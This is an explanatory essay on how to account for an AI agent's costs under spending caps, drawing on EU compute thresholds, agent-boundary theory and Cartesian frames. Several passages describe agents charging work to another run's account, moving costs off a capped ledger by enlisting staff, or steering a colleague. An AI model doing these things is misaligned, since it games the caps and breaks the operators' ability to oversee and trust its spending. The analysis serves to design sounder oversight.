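AI law faces a version of this problem because legislators use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, as a rough sign of what the model can do. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold must, among other things, evaluate the model, reduce its risks to society at large and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

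The word "cumulative" leaves room for argument about what belongs to a model's training. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and fine-tuning is a shorter later stage on selected data. The recital does not settle every case, such as when a developer trains three versions and discards two, or builds on a model that somebody else trained.

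Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out seven principles for such cases:

- Count all the cost and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
- Leave out whatever went into open resources that already existed and that the developer got for free.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
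- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
- Update the thresholds and the rules regularly.

Much of their argument is with two earlier proposals, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, and the other a June 2025 draft of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission finalised its guidelines the following month, so the comparison applies only to the draft.

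The sharpest disagreement is over distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The new model may need little computation of its own, because much of what it learns comes from the teacher's training. The Forum's rules did not count the teacher's computation, but the Commission's draft did, and Casper and colleagues agree with the Commission. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model had a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. They say DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its more powerful model R1, and that the $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1.

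Casper and colleagues also object to leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches, the lines of training that a developer tries and abandons. They argue that such narrow definitions let developers omit large parts of their work. There is a case for excluding discarded branches, since the final model contains nothing from them, but Casper and colleagues' rule counts all the computation the hardware performed, even if less would have been enough in theory. In the same way, an agent's ledger counts failed attempts even when only the last attempt produces anything useful.

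Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum that open resources should be left out, because records of how people made them are often incomplete and anyone can already use them without effort. This exemption creates a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the resources used to make it. To close the loophole, they suggest counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within the previous six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't split a project between them.

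Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risk, because otherwise a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to skip it. Their examples include filtering child abuse material out of training data and testing for threats to national security. They would require a written justification for each exemption, because developers could label ordinary improvements as safety work. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer who pays people to write training data spends more money but avoids the large amount of computation needed to generate it by machine.

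In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much training compute different techniques could save. Their proposals also covered the US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Improves performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Count it above 15% (for the American rule) |
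| Reusing an existing model, including by distillation | Cuts training compute by up to about 10 times | Adjust the count for the saving |
| Enlarging a model that is already trained | Saves 20% to 76% of training compute | Adjust the count for the saving |
| Using more compute for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer saves about 100 times in training | Take this compute into account |

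Suppose training a model from scratch would take 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. With the largest saving from reusing an existing model, it would take 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, and the result might be just as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos considered the Act unclear on whether to count the operations used to train the starting model if that model was itself below the threshold.

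The last technique in the table moves computation from training to when someone uses the model, so a threshold on training compute cannot cover that computation. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider training compute together with the compute used to run the model. They warn that their figures are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

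### Rules for an agent's ledger

The most direct lesson for agents is to charge work to the activity it serves, whichever program carries it out. Resource containers do this by sending the account along with the work, and attaching a run identifier to the $25 cloud job in the invented example would do the same. The rule works only if somebody other than the agent controls which account is charged. Otherwise, an agent near its limit could charge its remaining calls to another run's account.

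It is sometimes unclear which activity benefits from a cost. If an agent pays to clean a dataset that ten later runs use, an accountant could charge the first run for everything or divide the cost among all of them. Casper and colleagues' approach suggests charging the first run in full, because it spent the money, and treating the dataset as an existing resource for the others. This is simple but rewards an agent for waiting until another run has paid. The full charge is still safer for a hard cap, since nobody knows how many later runs there will be.

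The carbon rules show why one ledger is rarely enough and how to keep several without confusion. In the example, the main agent spends $50 directly ($20 on its own model calls and $30 on tool fees), and its three sub-agents spend $45 between them. A ledger of direct spending shows $50 for the main agent and $45 for the sub-agents, which adds up to the true total of $95. A ledger of responsibility shows $95 for the main agent, because it started the sub-agents, and still shows $45 for them. This adds up to $140 because the $45 is counted twice, in the same way that the electricity accounts add up to 60 tonnes.

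The firm's finance department needs the ledger of direct spending, because it wants every dollar to appear once. Anyone deciding whether the main agent is too expensive needs the ledger of responsibility, and a cap on the whole run should use it too. A firm could also keep a third, looser record of what the agent's requests cost other people, without adding it to either total. Similarly, the GHG Protocol's working group proposes that a company report emissions it controls operationally but not financially alongside its main total, without including them in it.

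A separate ledger can also protect work that a cap would discourage. An agent with $5 left may have to choose between finishing its report and checking the figures in it. A separate allowance for checking would remove that choice. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risk. The allowance would need the same safeguard as their exemption, because an agent could describe its ordinary work as checking.

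Finally, anyone who caps an agent's resource use should expect some of its work to move to whatever the ledger doesn't cover. The UK firms had a financial motive to shift their emissions, as Enron did to hide its debts, but an agent can move resource use off its ledger without any such motive, just by asking a colleague for help. Developers may also train or adjust agents to finish more tasks under a fixed token budget, which favours methods that use few tokens, even if they use a lot of something else.

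Deng and colleagues could detect the shift only because someone had estimated scope 3 emissions, which the law did not require. For agents, this is a reason to measure some resources without capping them, starting before the cap on other resources takes effect. If token spending then falls by a third while cloud charges and staff hours rise, the operator can see that the cap has moved part of the cost, whereas the token count alone would suggest a saving.

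## Is there a fact about where an agent ends?

The rules for emissions, debts and training compute draw boundaries to suit a purpose, because nothing about a tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, determines which company it belongs to. AI agents might be different. If the report-writing agent had a real edge, as a cell has a membrane, finding it would show which of the agent's four totals, from $20 to $400, is correct. Researchers in agent foundations, the field that studies what agents are and how they could reason, have looked for such an edge using probability theory and causal experiments. Some theorists doubt that an agent has only one edge.

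### An agent inside its own world

Most formal theories of rational choice assume a Cartesian boundary between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents in *Embedded Agency* (2019) to explain how much depends on this assumption. Alexei plays a video game. He learns about it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes in button presses and returns images. He is outside the game and never has to think about himself. Emmy is a robot who is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no such function to give inputs to, because her own choice is an event in that world.

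Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of ideal reasoning, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected reward across the environments that fit its observations. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. AIXI's definition sets the boundary between agent and world, so nobody has to look for it.

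Emmy has no such boundary. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents embedded in their environment lack well-defined input and output channels. They are also smaller than the environment, can reason about and change themselves, and are made of the same kinds of parts as everything around them. The report-writing agent is in Emmy's position. Suppose it saves notes to a file on the firm's server and reads them the next day. Reading the file could be an observation of the outside world or a step in the agent's own thinking, and another program may have edited the file overnight. Somebody has to decide whether to treat the storage as the agent's memory or as part of its surroundings.

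Copies of an agent make its boundary even harder to locate. If two Emmys run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy may think she controls both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. This matters for spending because if ten copies of an agent get the same prompt and the same offer of a $10 dataset, whatever leads one of them to buy it will probably lead the others to buy it too, in which case the decision costs $100.

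An embedded agent can also have trouble reasoning about its own choices. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. To compare the options, it calculates its expected gain from taking each one. But if it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and the expected gain from taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

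Replacing probabilities with proofs does not help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement. Here the statement is "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the agent eventually finds it.

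An accountant faces a milder form of this problem. To work out what resources an agent's decision used, the accountant has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had decided otherwise, and that requires separating the decision from everything else in the world.

Any boundary may also contain more than one agent. An agent with a large goal might start a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the two could conflict. Demski and Garrabrant warn that sub-agents can arise by accident, because a search through a rich enough set of possibilities may turn up something that pursues its own goal.

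*Embedded Agency* establishes that the standard theory assumes the agent's edge, so nobody can use the theory to find it. Because the paper is an informal survey of unsolved problems, it does not prove that agents have no edges.

### Statistical boundaries

Statistics offers a way to look for a boundary without assuming one. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once you know the values of the blanket, looking inside tells you nothing more about the outside. If I stands for the inside, O for the outside and B for the blanket, the condition is

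P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized Markov blankets as a way to represent the boundaries of agents. Skin is an intuitive example. If someone knew everything that happened at the surface of a person's body, studying the person's organs would barely help them predict the weather. For a software agent, the blanket might be the complete record of the messages it sends and receives.

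One objection to using Markov blankets to define an agent's boundary is that agents move. In a network of variables that each describe one place at one time, it is easy to draw a blanket around a stone, or around something moving at a fixed velocity, because the same variables always contain it. But an agent that goes left or right depending on what it sees can occupy different places, so no fixed set of variables always contains all of the agent and nothing else.

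Software agents move in this way too. Suppose the report-writing agent runs its cloud job on whichever of two servers is cheaper that day. A blanket around both servers also includes other customers' work, while a blanket around one misses the job on some days. Learning which server the agent will choose doesn't solve this, because a blanket is a feature of the whole probability model before any particular values are learned. Once every value is known, there is nothing left to learn from any variable, so any set would count as a blanket.

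A modeller could instead include a variable for "the state of the agent, wherever it is". The blanket would then work, but the modeller would already have identified the agent in order to build the model.

The objection depends on the assumption that a blanket has to be made up of variables in the original network. It fails under a broader definition, in which any quantity that the state of the world determines can be part of a blanket. Examples are "the temperature at the surface of the skin", which is defined even as the skin moves, and "the messages sent by the process with this identifier", which is defined whichever server the cloud job is running on.

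However, the broader definition can lose the direction of influence. In a causal network, arrows run from causes to effects, so we can say which boundary variables carry influence in and which carry it out. We may not be able to do this for an arbitrary quantity that makes the two sides independent. This is a serious loss for a ledger, because if we know only that information crossed the boundary, we can't distinguish a charge the agent causes from one that somebody else imposes on it.

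Shared models cause a further difficulty. If nobody knows how a new model reacts to misleading invoices, someone who had read every message one copy sent or received could still learn something about how other copies will react by studying that copy's internal computation. To restore independence, the blanket would have to include the model's parameters, which all the copies share.

Even when blankets exist, there are usually several. In the report-writing example, the model exchanges text with the scaffold, and the scaffold exchanges requests and replies with vendors. If nothing else connects them, the record of the text is a blanket around the model, and the record of the requests and replies is a blanket around the model and scaffold together. The first blanket gives a ledger of $20 and the second a ledger of $95, and both fit the definition equally well.

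Critics object that this approach mistakes a modelling device for a thing in the world. A Markov blanket belongs to a probability model, and someone who models the same system differently will find different blankets. Defenders can answer that there is no reason to expect a single boundary, since a living body also has useful boundaries at the cell, the organ and the skin. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an accountant decide between $20 and $95.

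### Testing for agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

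Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese by going right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and the chance by going left is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four.

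To turn this into a general procedure, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in the model a partner called its mechanism, which describes how the variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its choice of direction is its decision rule. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Change one variable while holding all the others fixed, and record which of them respond. Doing this for every pair produces a map of causes.
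2. Note which mechanisms respond to changes in other mechanisms, as the mouse's decision rule responds to the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
3. Cut some of the links and repeat the test. If the mouse's position had no bearing on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. If its choice of direction had no effect on anything, it would stop responding altogether, so its responses are there for the sake of their effects.
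4. Label the variable that adapts as a decision and the variable it adapts to for its own sake as a goal. Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. These include that agents always respond optimally, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agent can find out about. In practice this means running the system through the changed situation repeatedly until its behaviour settles.

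The test sometimes puts an agent's boundary in an unexpected place. An ordinary thermostat would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The policy no longer adapts after training, so in general only the training process passes the test. As an accounting rule, this would put the developer's training run inside the agent, unlike any of the four boundaries in the invented example.

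Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their parameters are usually frozen too, but they can respond to what they read. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human in words that the consequences of an action have changed, and the same is true of a language model. An agent that reads that a vendor has doubled its prices and then switches to another has arguably adapted without retraining.

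### The answer depends on the variables

The procedure needs a list of variables before it can start, and it also needs to know which are mechanisms and how to measure and change each one. Kenton and colleagues are open about the consequences. They describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a factory makes from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. Three people who model this situation with different variables get different results:

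| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | The blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | The thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint | A particular kind of thermometer |

None of these descriptions is wrong. Somebody did make a decision about the thermometer to get correct readings, and somebody drew the blueprint to get that kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues also say that the level of detail in the variables may affect whether the procedure finds any agent at all. They offer advice on choosing variables, such as including the aspects of the world we care about, but no procedure for choosing them.

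MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the procedure because a person has to label the mechanisms by hand, and because it only shows whether something is an agent, not how strongly it pursues a goal. They instead score a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues a goal than if we assume it acts at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider every level of competence and use the one that predicts best.

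Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

This solves the problem of degree but not the problem of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If the goal can be about a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would be uninformative. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure.

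An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much the choice of goal matters. In a simulated grid, an agent had to reach a target area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the best policy's score for the intended goal fell, because it became easier to succeed by accident. The score stayed high when they included other possible goals in the measure, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the target area and so seemed to pursue a narrower goal than the one it had been given. They therefore treat a score as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when the score gives no evidence of them.

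### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that an observer makes before looking. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each depends on a choice:

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
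|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What counts as inside | A stick can be part of the person using it or part of the world |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include in the model | A wall falls over, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
| It adapts to reach the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

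The argument about goals rests on a known result in reinforcement learning. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what a system is trying to do, and has to add some principle, such as preferring simple goals, to rule out goals that fit any behaviour. The argument about sources of action relies on work by Kenton and colleagues.

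Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a reference frame to later work. They also recognise that the boundary may be different in kind from the other conditions, because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about. A person and a person holding a stick would naturally have different properties. For resource accounting, though, the boundary is the condition that matters most, because the firm already knows that its AI agent pursues a goal and wants to know which costs belong to it.

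If agency always depends on a frame, it may seem to depend on the observer and not on the system. An observer could make a rock an agent by describing it as wanting to roll downhill, and an operator could make an AI agent a mere tool by describing it differently.

Even if the answer depends on a frame, people who share the frame can agree on it. A train passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but two people who measure the passenger's speed carefully in the same frame will get the same result. In the same way, two experimenters who agree on the variables and the interventions should agree on whether a firm adapts its prices. Some frames are also more useful than others. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds no predictions to those we can already make from gravity, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become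 a principle for choosing frames.

The comparison with speed is imperfect. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has such rules for agency. Physicists also rarely have a financial interest in which frame they use. The operator of a capped agent does, because it can keep the agent within its limit by choosing a frame that leaves out the parts that use the most resources. The worry that an agent's boundary depends on the observer is therefore more serious in accounting than in the theory of agency.

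### What changes with the boundary

Some quantities do stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn, and *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) identifies them for reinforcement learning. Its starting example is a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen, which programmers usually shrink first to save computing power. The shrinking can count as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program does the same thing either way, but the best possible way for the agent to play may be different, because large images contain information that small ones lack.

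Suppose a computer tosses a virtual coin, and a player wins $1 for guessing the result. The toss comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output depends only on its internal state. If the boundary lets the agent observe that state, the best policy uses it to win every time. If the agent sees only the screen, no policy can earn more than 50 cents a round on average. A player who always guesses heads earns 50 cents a round on average under either boundary.

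Jiang shows that this holds generally. The optimal policy, its value and the functions that learning algorithms use to estimate value all depend on the boundary. The average reward of a fixed policy does not, because you can measure it by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends. At one extreme, any problem can be described so that all the randomness is settled in advance, and the optimal policy is then that of a player who knows every random outcome before it happens.

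The choice of boundary can also change what a theorem guarantees. Jiang's smallest example has one available action and two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If we describe them as a single situation with a random reward, a standard result guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If we describe them as two situations, a version of the same result guarantees only −0.5, although the learner gets 0.5 on average either way. Jiang proves alternative guarantees that don't depend on the boundary, because they refer only to the learner's predictions and to averages over data it could naturally collect. He doesn't recommend abandoning the usual methods, which are mathematically easier to work with.

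Likewise, the events in the invented example and their costs are the same under all four boundaries, but the agent's best plan is not. Suppose another sub-agent could have done the colleague's three hours of work for $40. This would have saved $110 overall, but it would have raised the scaffold's ledger from $95 to $135 and broken the cap. Under a cap at the scaffold, the best permitted plan is therefore to email the colleague. If the ledger included her time, using the sub-agent would be the cheaper choice. The boundary affects how an agent should act under its cap as well as how the firm records what it did.

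### Checking whether a boundary splits an agent

Experiments can't choose a boundary, but they can show that a particular one is misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each available action would bring, and the actor aims to pick the action with the highest prediction.

Modeling this system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world or the reward, since the critic's only goal is accuracy. Together, the actor and critic do try to get more reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake because it finds that the actor adapts too, and so identifies two agents. A less detailed model that treats the actor and critic as a single unit is also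 correct, and it shows the attempt to influence the reward.

A firm could make a similar mistake by capping only an AI agent's main loop, on the grounds that the main loop just writes instructions and the sub-agents do the buying. To test this boundary, the firm could vary how much paid data improves the grade of a finished report, let the agents learn about the change over many trial runs, and watch what they buy. If the sub-agents start buying more data whenever it raises the grade, while the main loop's own bill stays at $20, then the purchases serve the main loop's goal. The boundary therefore divides a system that works towards one goal, and the ledger covers only part of what that system spends.

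The same kind of test can apply to people outside the software. To make systems that recommend online content safer, some researchers had proposed rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The systems would then have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this proposal. If the developers build the model from records of past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. The system would be adapting to the way it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that the influence is directed at a goal. A tester could likewise ask whether the report-writing agent would write different emails if the colleague responded to them differently.

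A positive result would be evidence that the agent is steering the colleague, but it wouldn't settle whether her $150 belongs in the ledger. Also, when Kenton and colleagues applied the procedure to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it wrongly attributed all their decisions to a single agent. It might make the same mistake with an AI agent and a colleague who both want a good report.

Tests like these are practical for software that a firm can run hundreds of times in a controlled setting, but much less so for a vendor's systems or a member of staff. They also can't detect the effect of a variable the tester has left out. If nobody lists the colleague's time, no number of trial runs will show that the agent depends on it. The firm therefore has to decide which people and resources to watch before an experiment can show whether its ledger has split one agent into two.

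## How can a cap be written if the boundary is a choice?

Abel and colleagues treat the boundary as one of the things an observer chooses before looking for an agent. A firm can accept this and still write a precise cap if it can work out what each choice would change. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, developed a theory for comparing such choices. Garrabrant (2020) gives its basic definitions in *Cartesian Frames*, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present part of it to philosophers in a paper with the same title.

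### An agent as the rows of a matrix

The theory starts with a set W of possible worlds, which can be whole histories of what might happen. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of options open to the agent and E is the set of ways the rest of the world could be. The dot is a function that takes one element of each and returns the world that results, so a · e = w. A small frame fits in a matrix, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and the resulting worlds in the cells.

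The same worlds can fill many different matrices, and each is one way of dividing them between an agent and its surroundings. The agent needs no fixed input and output channels, which *Embedded Agency* found that real agents lack. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the essay that opens Garrabrant's online series on the theory, gives the example of a speaker who wonders whether her output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Garrabrant asks instead which facts about the world the agent can force to be true or false. For a set S of worlds that share some property:

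- S is ensurable if some option a puts a · e in S for every e. Some row then lies wholly in S.
- S is preventable if some option a keeps a · e out of S for every e. Some row then lies wholly outside S.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
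| Leave it at home | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one row guarantees it and the other rules it out. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain. If it can check the weather first, it gains two rows, "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun", and can ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one.

Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure the weaker property that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

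### A cap as a set of worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss resource caps, so the translation below applies their definitions but is not one of their results. Let u(w) be the amount that some ledger records in world w. A cap of B on that ledger is the set of worlds

S = {w in W : u(w) ≤ B}.

The agent can keep to the cap if S is ensurable, meaning that at least one row of the matrix lies entirely in S. The cap is enforced if every cell of the matrix lies in S, so that the cap holds whatever the agent chooses and whatever happens outside it.

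A smaller version of the report-writing case shows the difference. The agent can write the whole report itself for $95. Alternatively, it can write an outline for $40 and email the colleague to ask her to finish it. If she declines, the firm gets only the outline. If she agrees, her time ($150) and the dataset ($60) add $210. Total spending is then:

| | She would decline | She would agree |
|---|---|---|
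| The agent does the work itself | $95 | $95 |
| The agent asks the colleague | $40 | $250 |

Suppose the firm caps total spending at $100. Every outcome in the first row is within the cap, so the agent can keep to the cap by choosing that row. The cap isn't enforced, because one cell contains $250. The agent also doesn't control, in Garrabrant's sense, whether the cap holds, because none of its rows is certain to break it. If the agent asks, the outcome depends on the colleague.

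If the firm caps only the charges to the agent's own account at $100, both cells in the first row become $95 and both in the second become $40. This cap is enforced, but the report can still cost $250, because the colleague's salary and her card are on other ledgers.

The agent's account also leaves out the colleague's decision. Garrabrant et al. describe how a frame changes when we replace detailed worlds with coarser ones. In their example, someone may end up with an apple, an orange or chocolate, and the coarse description records only how much they enjoy it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns for "only apples are available" and "only oranges are available" become identical, and they treat a frame with duplicate columns as equivalent to one without them. The agent's account is also a coarse description. Both of its columns read $95 and $40, so one is redundant,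 and removing it removes the colleague's decision from the matrix. Anyone who sees only the account sees an agent with two options, and asking for help looks $55 cheaper.

### Adding and removing options

An agent that gains options never loses the ability to stay within a cap. If one of its options stays within the cap whatever the environment does, that option is still there after the agent gets a new tool. Garrabrant proves more generally in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that an ensurable set stays ensurable if we add rows (the agent's options) or remove columns (the environment's options).

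But adding a row can leave a cap unenforced. If the firm lets the agent hire freelancers through its account, it adds a row, and if a freelancer can cost $130, the account cap is no longer enforced. A firm that relies on an enforced cap therefore has to check it again whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

The firm can also remove rows, which Garrabrant calls committing. The agent that remains is a subagent of the original, which here means the same agent with fewer options. (The theory uses the word more broadly than software developers do, who use "sub-agent" to mean a separate worker.) In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a new road through the countryside, and she becomes a subagent of her earlier self by ruling out the country road. If the firm stops the agent from emailing staff, only the $95 row remains, which enforces the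 cap on total spending. But every report then costs $95, even when a $40 outline would have been good enough.

Removing columns is called assuming. If the firm assumes that staff always decline requests from software, only $95 and $40 remain, and the total cap looks enforced although the firm has done nothing to enforce it. The firm could make the assumption true by telling staff not to accept work from the agent, but until then the cap depends on a guess that the colleague will decline.

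Garrabrant's definitions treat agent and environment symmetrically, so swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives another valid frame. In this frame, the colleague chooses whether to agree or decline, and the agent is part of her environment. Declining leads to $95 or $40, so she can keep the total within the cap by herself, as the agent can. Neither can be sure of breaking the cap alone, because the $250 world requires the agent to ask and the colleague to agree.

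An agent may also be unable to guarantee that it will stay under a cap. Suppose a supplier might send a bill for $120 whatever the agent does. Like the meteor, the bill adds a column that the agent can't rule out by choosing a row. The agent then couldn't guarantee that it would follow an instruction to stay under $100. It could still guarantee the weaker property that spending stays under $100 if the bill doesn't arrive.

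### An instruction that no agent can follow

Leaving the matrix alone and telling the agent to "ask the colleague if total spending will stay within $100, and otherwise do the work yourself" fails if the colleague would agree, because no option then follows the instruction. If the agent asks her, the total is $250, so it should have done the work itself. If it does the work itself, the total is $95, which is within the cap, so it should have asked.

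The problem is general. Garrabrant says an agent can observe whether a property holds if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. He proves that this is possible only if the agent's choice makes no difference to the property, so every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. It follows that no property is both observable and controllable, as long as the environment has at least one possible state. In the cap example, the column in which the colleague would agree contains both $95 and $250, so the agent can't make its choice depend on whether the cap will be kept.

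A workable instruction refers to something already settled when the agent chooses, such as the running total, which Microsoft's system reads before each call, or an estimate the colleague gives in advance. The agent can follow the instruction "If her estimate would take the total above $100, do the work yourself," but it protects the cap only if her estimate is accurate.

Whether an agent can guarantee a cap also depends on when you check. Frames don't include time explicitly, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explains in the Alignment Newsletter how to represent it with them. In chess, each move a player makes passes from her options into her surroundings, so she controls less and can observe more as the game goes on. Once the report-writing agent has sent its email, the first row is no longer available. Only $40 and $250 remain, so the agent can no longer guarantee the cap, as it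 could have before sending the email.

### Moving the colleague inside the agent

A team and its members are agents at different scales. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later essay in Garrabrant's series, compares an agent and its subagent to a football team and one of its players. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a personal assistant in a company might be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole company, but not of the finance department.

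Shah gives an example of how control changes with scale. Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and all that matters is whether anyone presses it. As a team, they completely control whether it gets pressed. Alice alone can ensure that it gets pressed, but she can't ensure that it doesn't, because Bob is part of her environment.

Garrabrant calls it internalizing when a choice moves from the environment into the agent, and externalizing when it moves the other way. If we internalize the colleague's decision, the agent becomes the software and the colleague together. It has four options, and the environment has nothing left to decide:

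| Joint option | Total spending |
|---|---|
| The software does the work, and she would have declined | $95 |
| The software does the work, and she would have agreed | $95 |
| The software asks, and she declines | $40 |
| The software asks, and she agrees | $250 |

Forbidding the last row would enforce the cap on total spending and leave the other three options open. In the two-by-two matrix, the firm had to forbid asking altogether to get the same guarantee.

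Internalizing the colleague gives the firm no power over her. Shah warns that internalizing something merely assumes control over it. If we internalize the weather, we get a matrix in which the agent decides whether it rains, but the agent still can't control the rain. In the same way, deleting the $250 row on paper doesn't stop the colleague from saying yes. If the firm can change only the software's settings, it can only remove the option of asking her altogether. To forbid just the $250 row, it would need a way to constrain her, such as requiring a manager to approve staff time spent on the agent's requests.

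The boundary can also move inwards. Suppose the scaffold decides whether to email staff, and we draw the agent's boundary around the model alone. With that decision externalized, the model has one option and faces four possible environments, one of which costs $250. The cap on total spending now looks like this under the three boundaries:

| What counts as the agent | Size of the matrix | Can the agent keep the cap? | Is the cap enforced? |
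|---|---|---|---|
| The model, without the decision to ask | One row, four columns | No | No |
| The software | Two rows, two columns | Yes | No |
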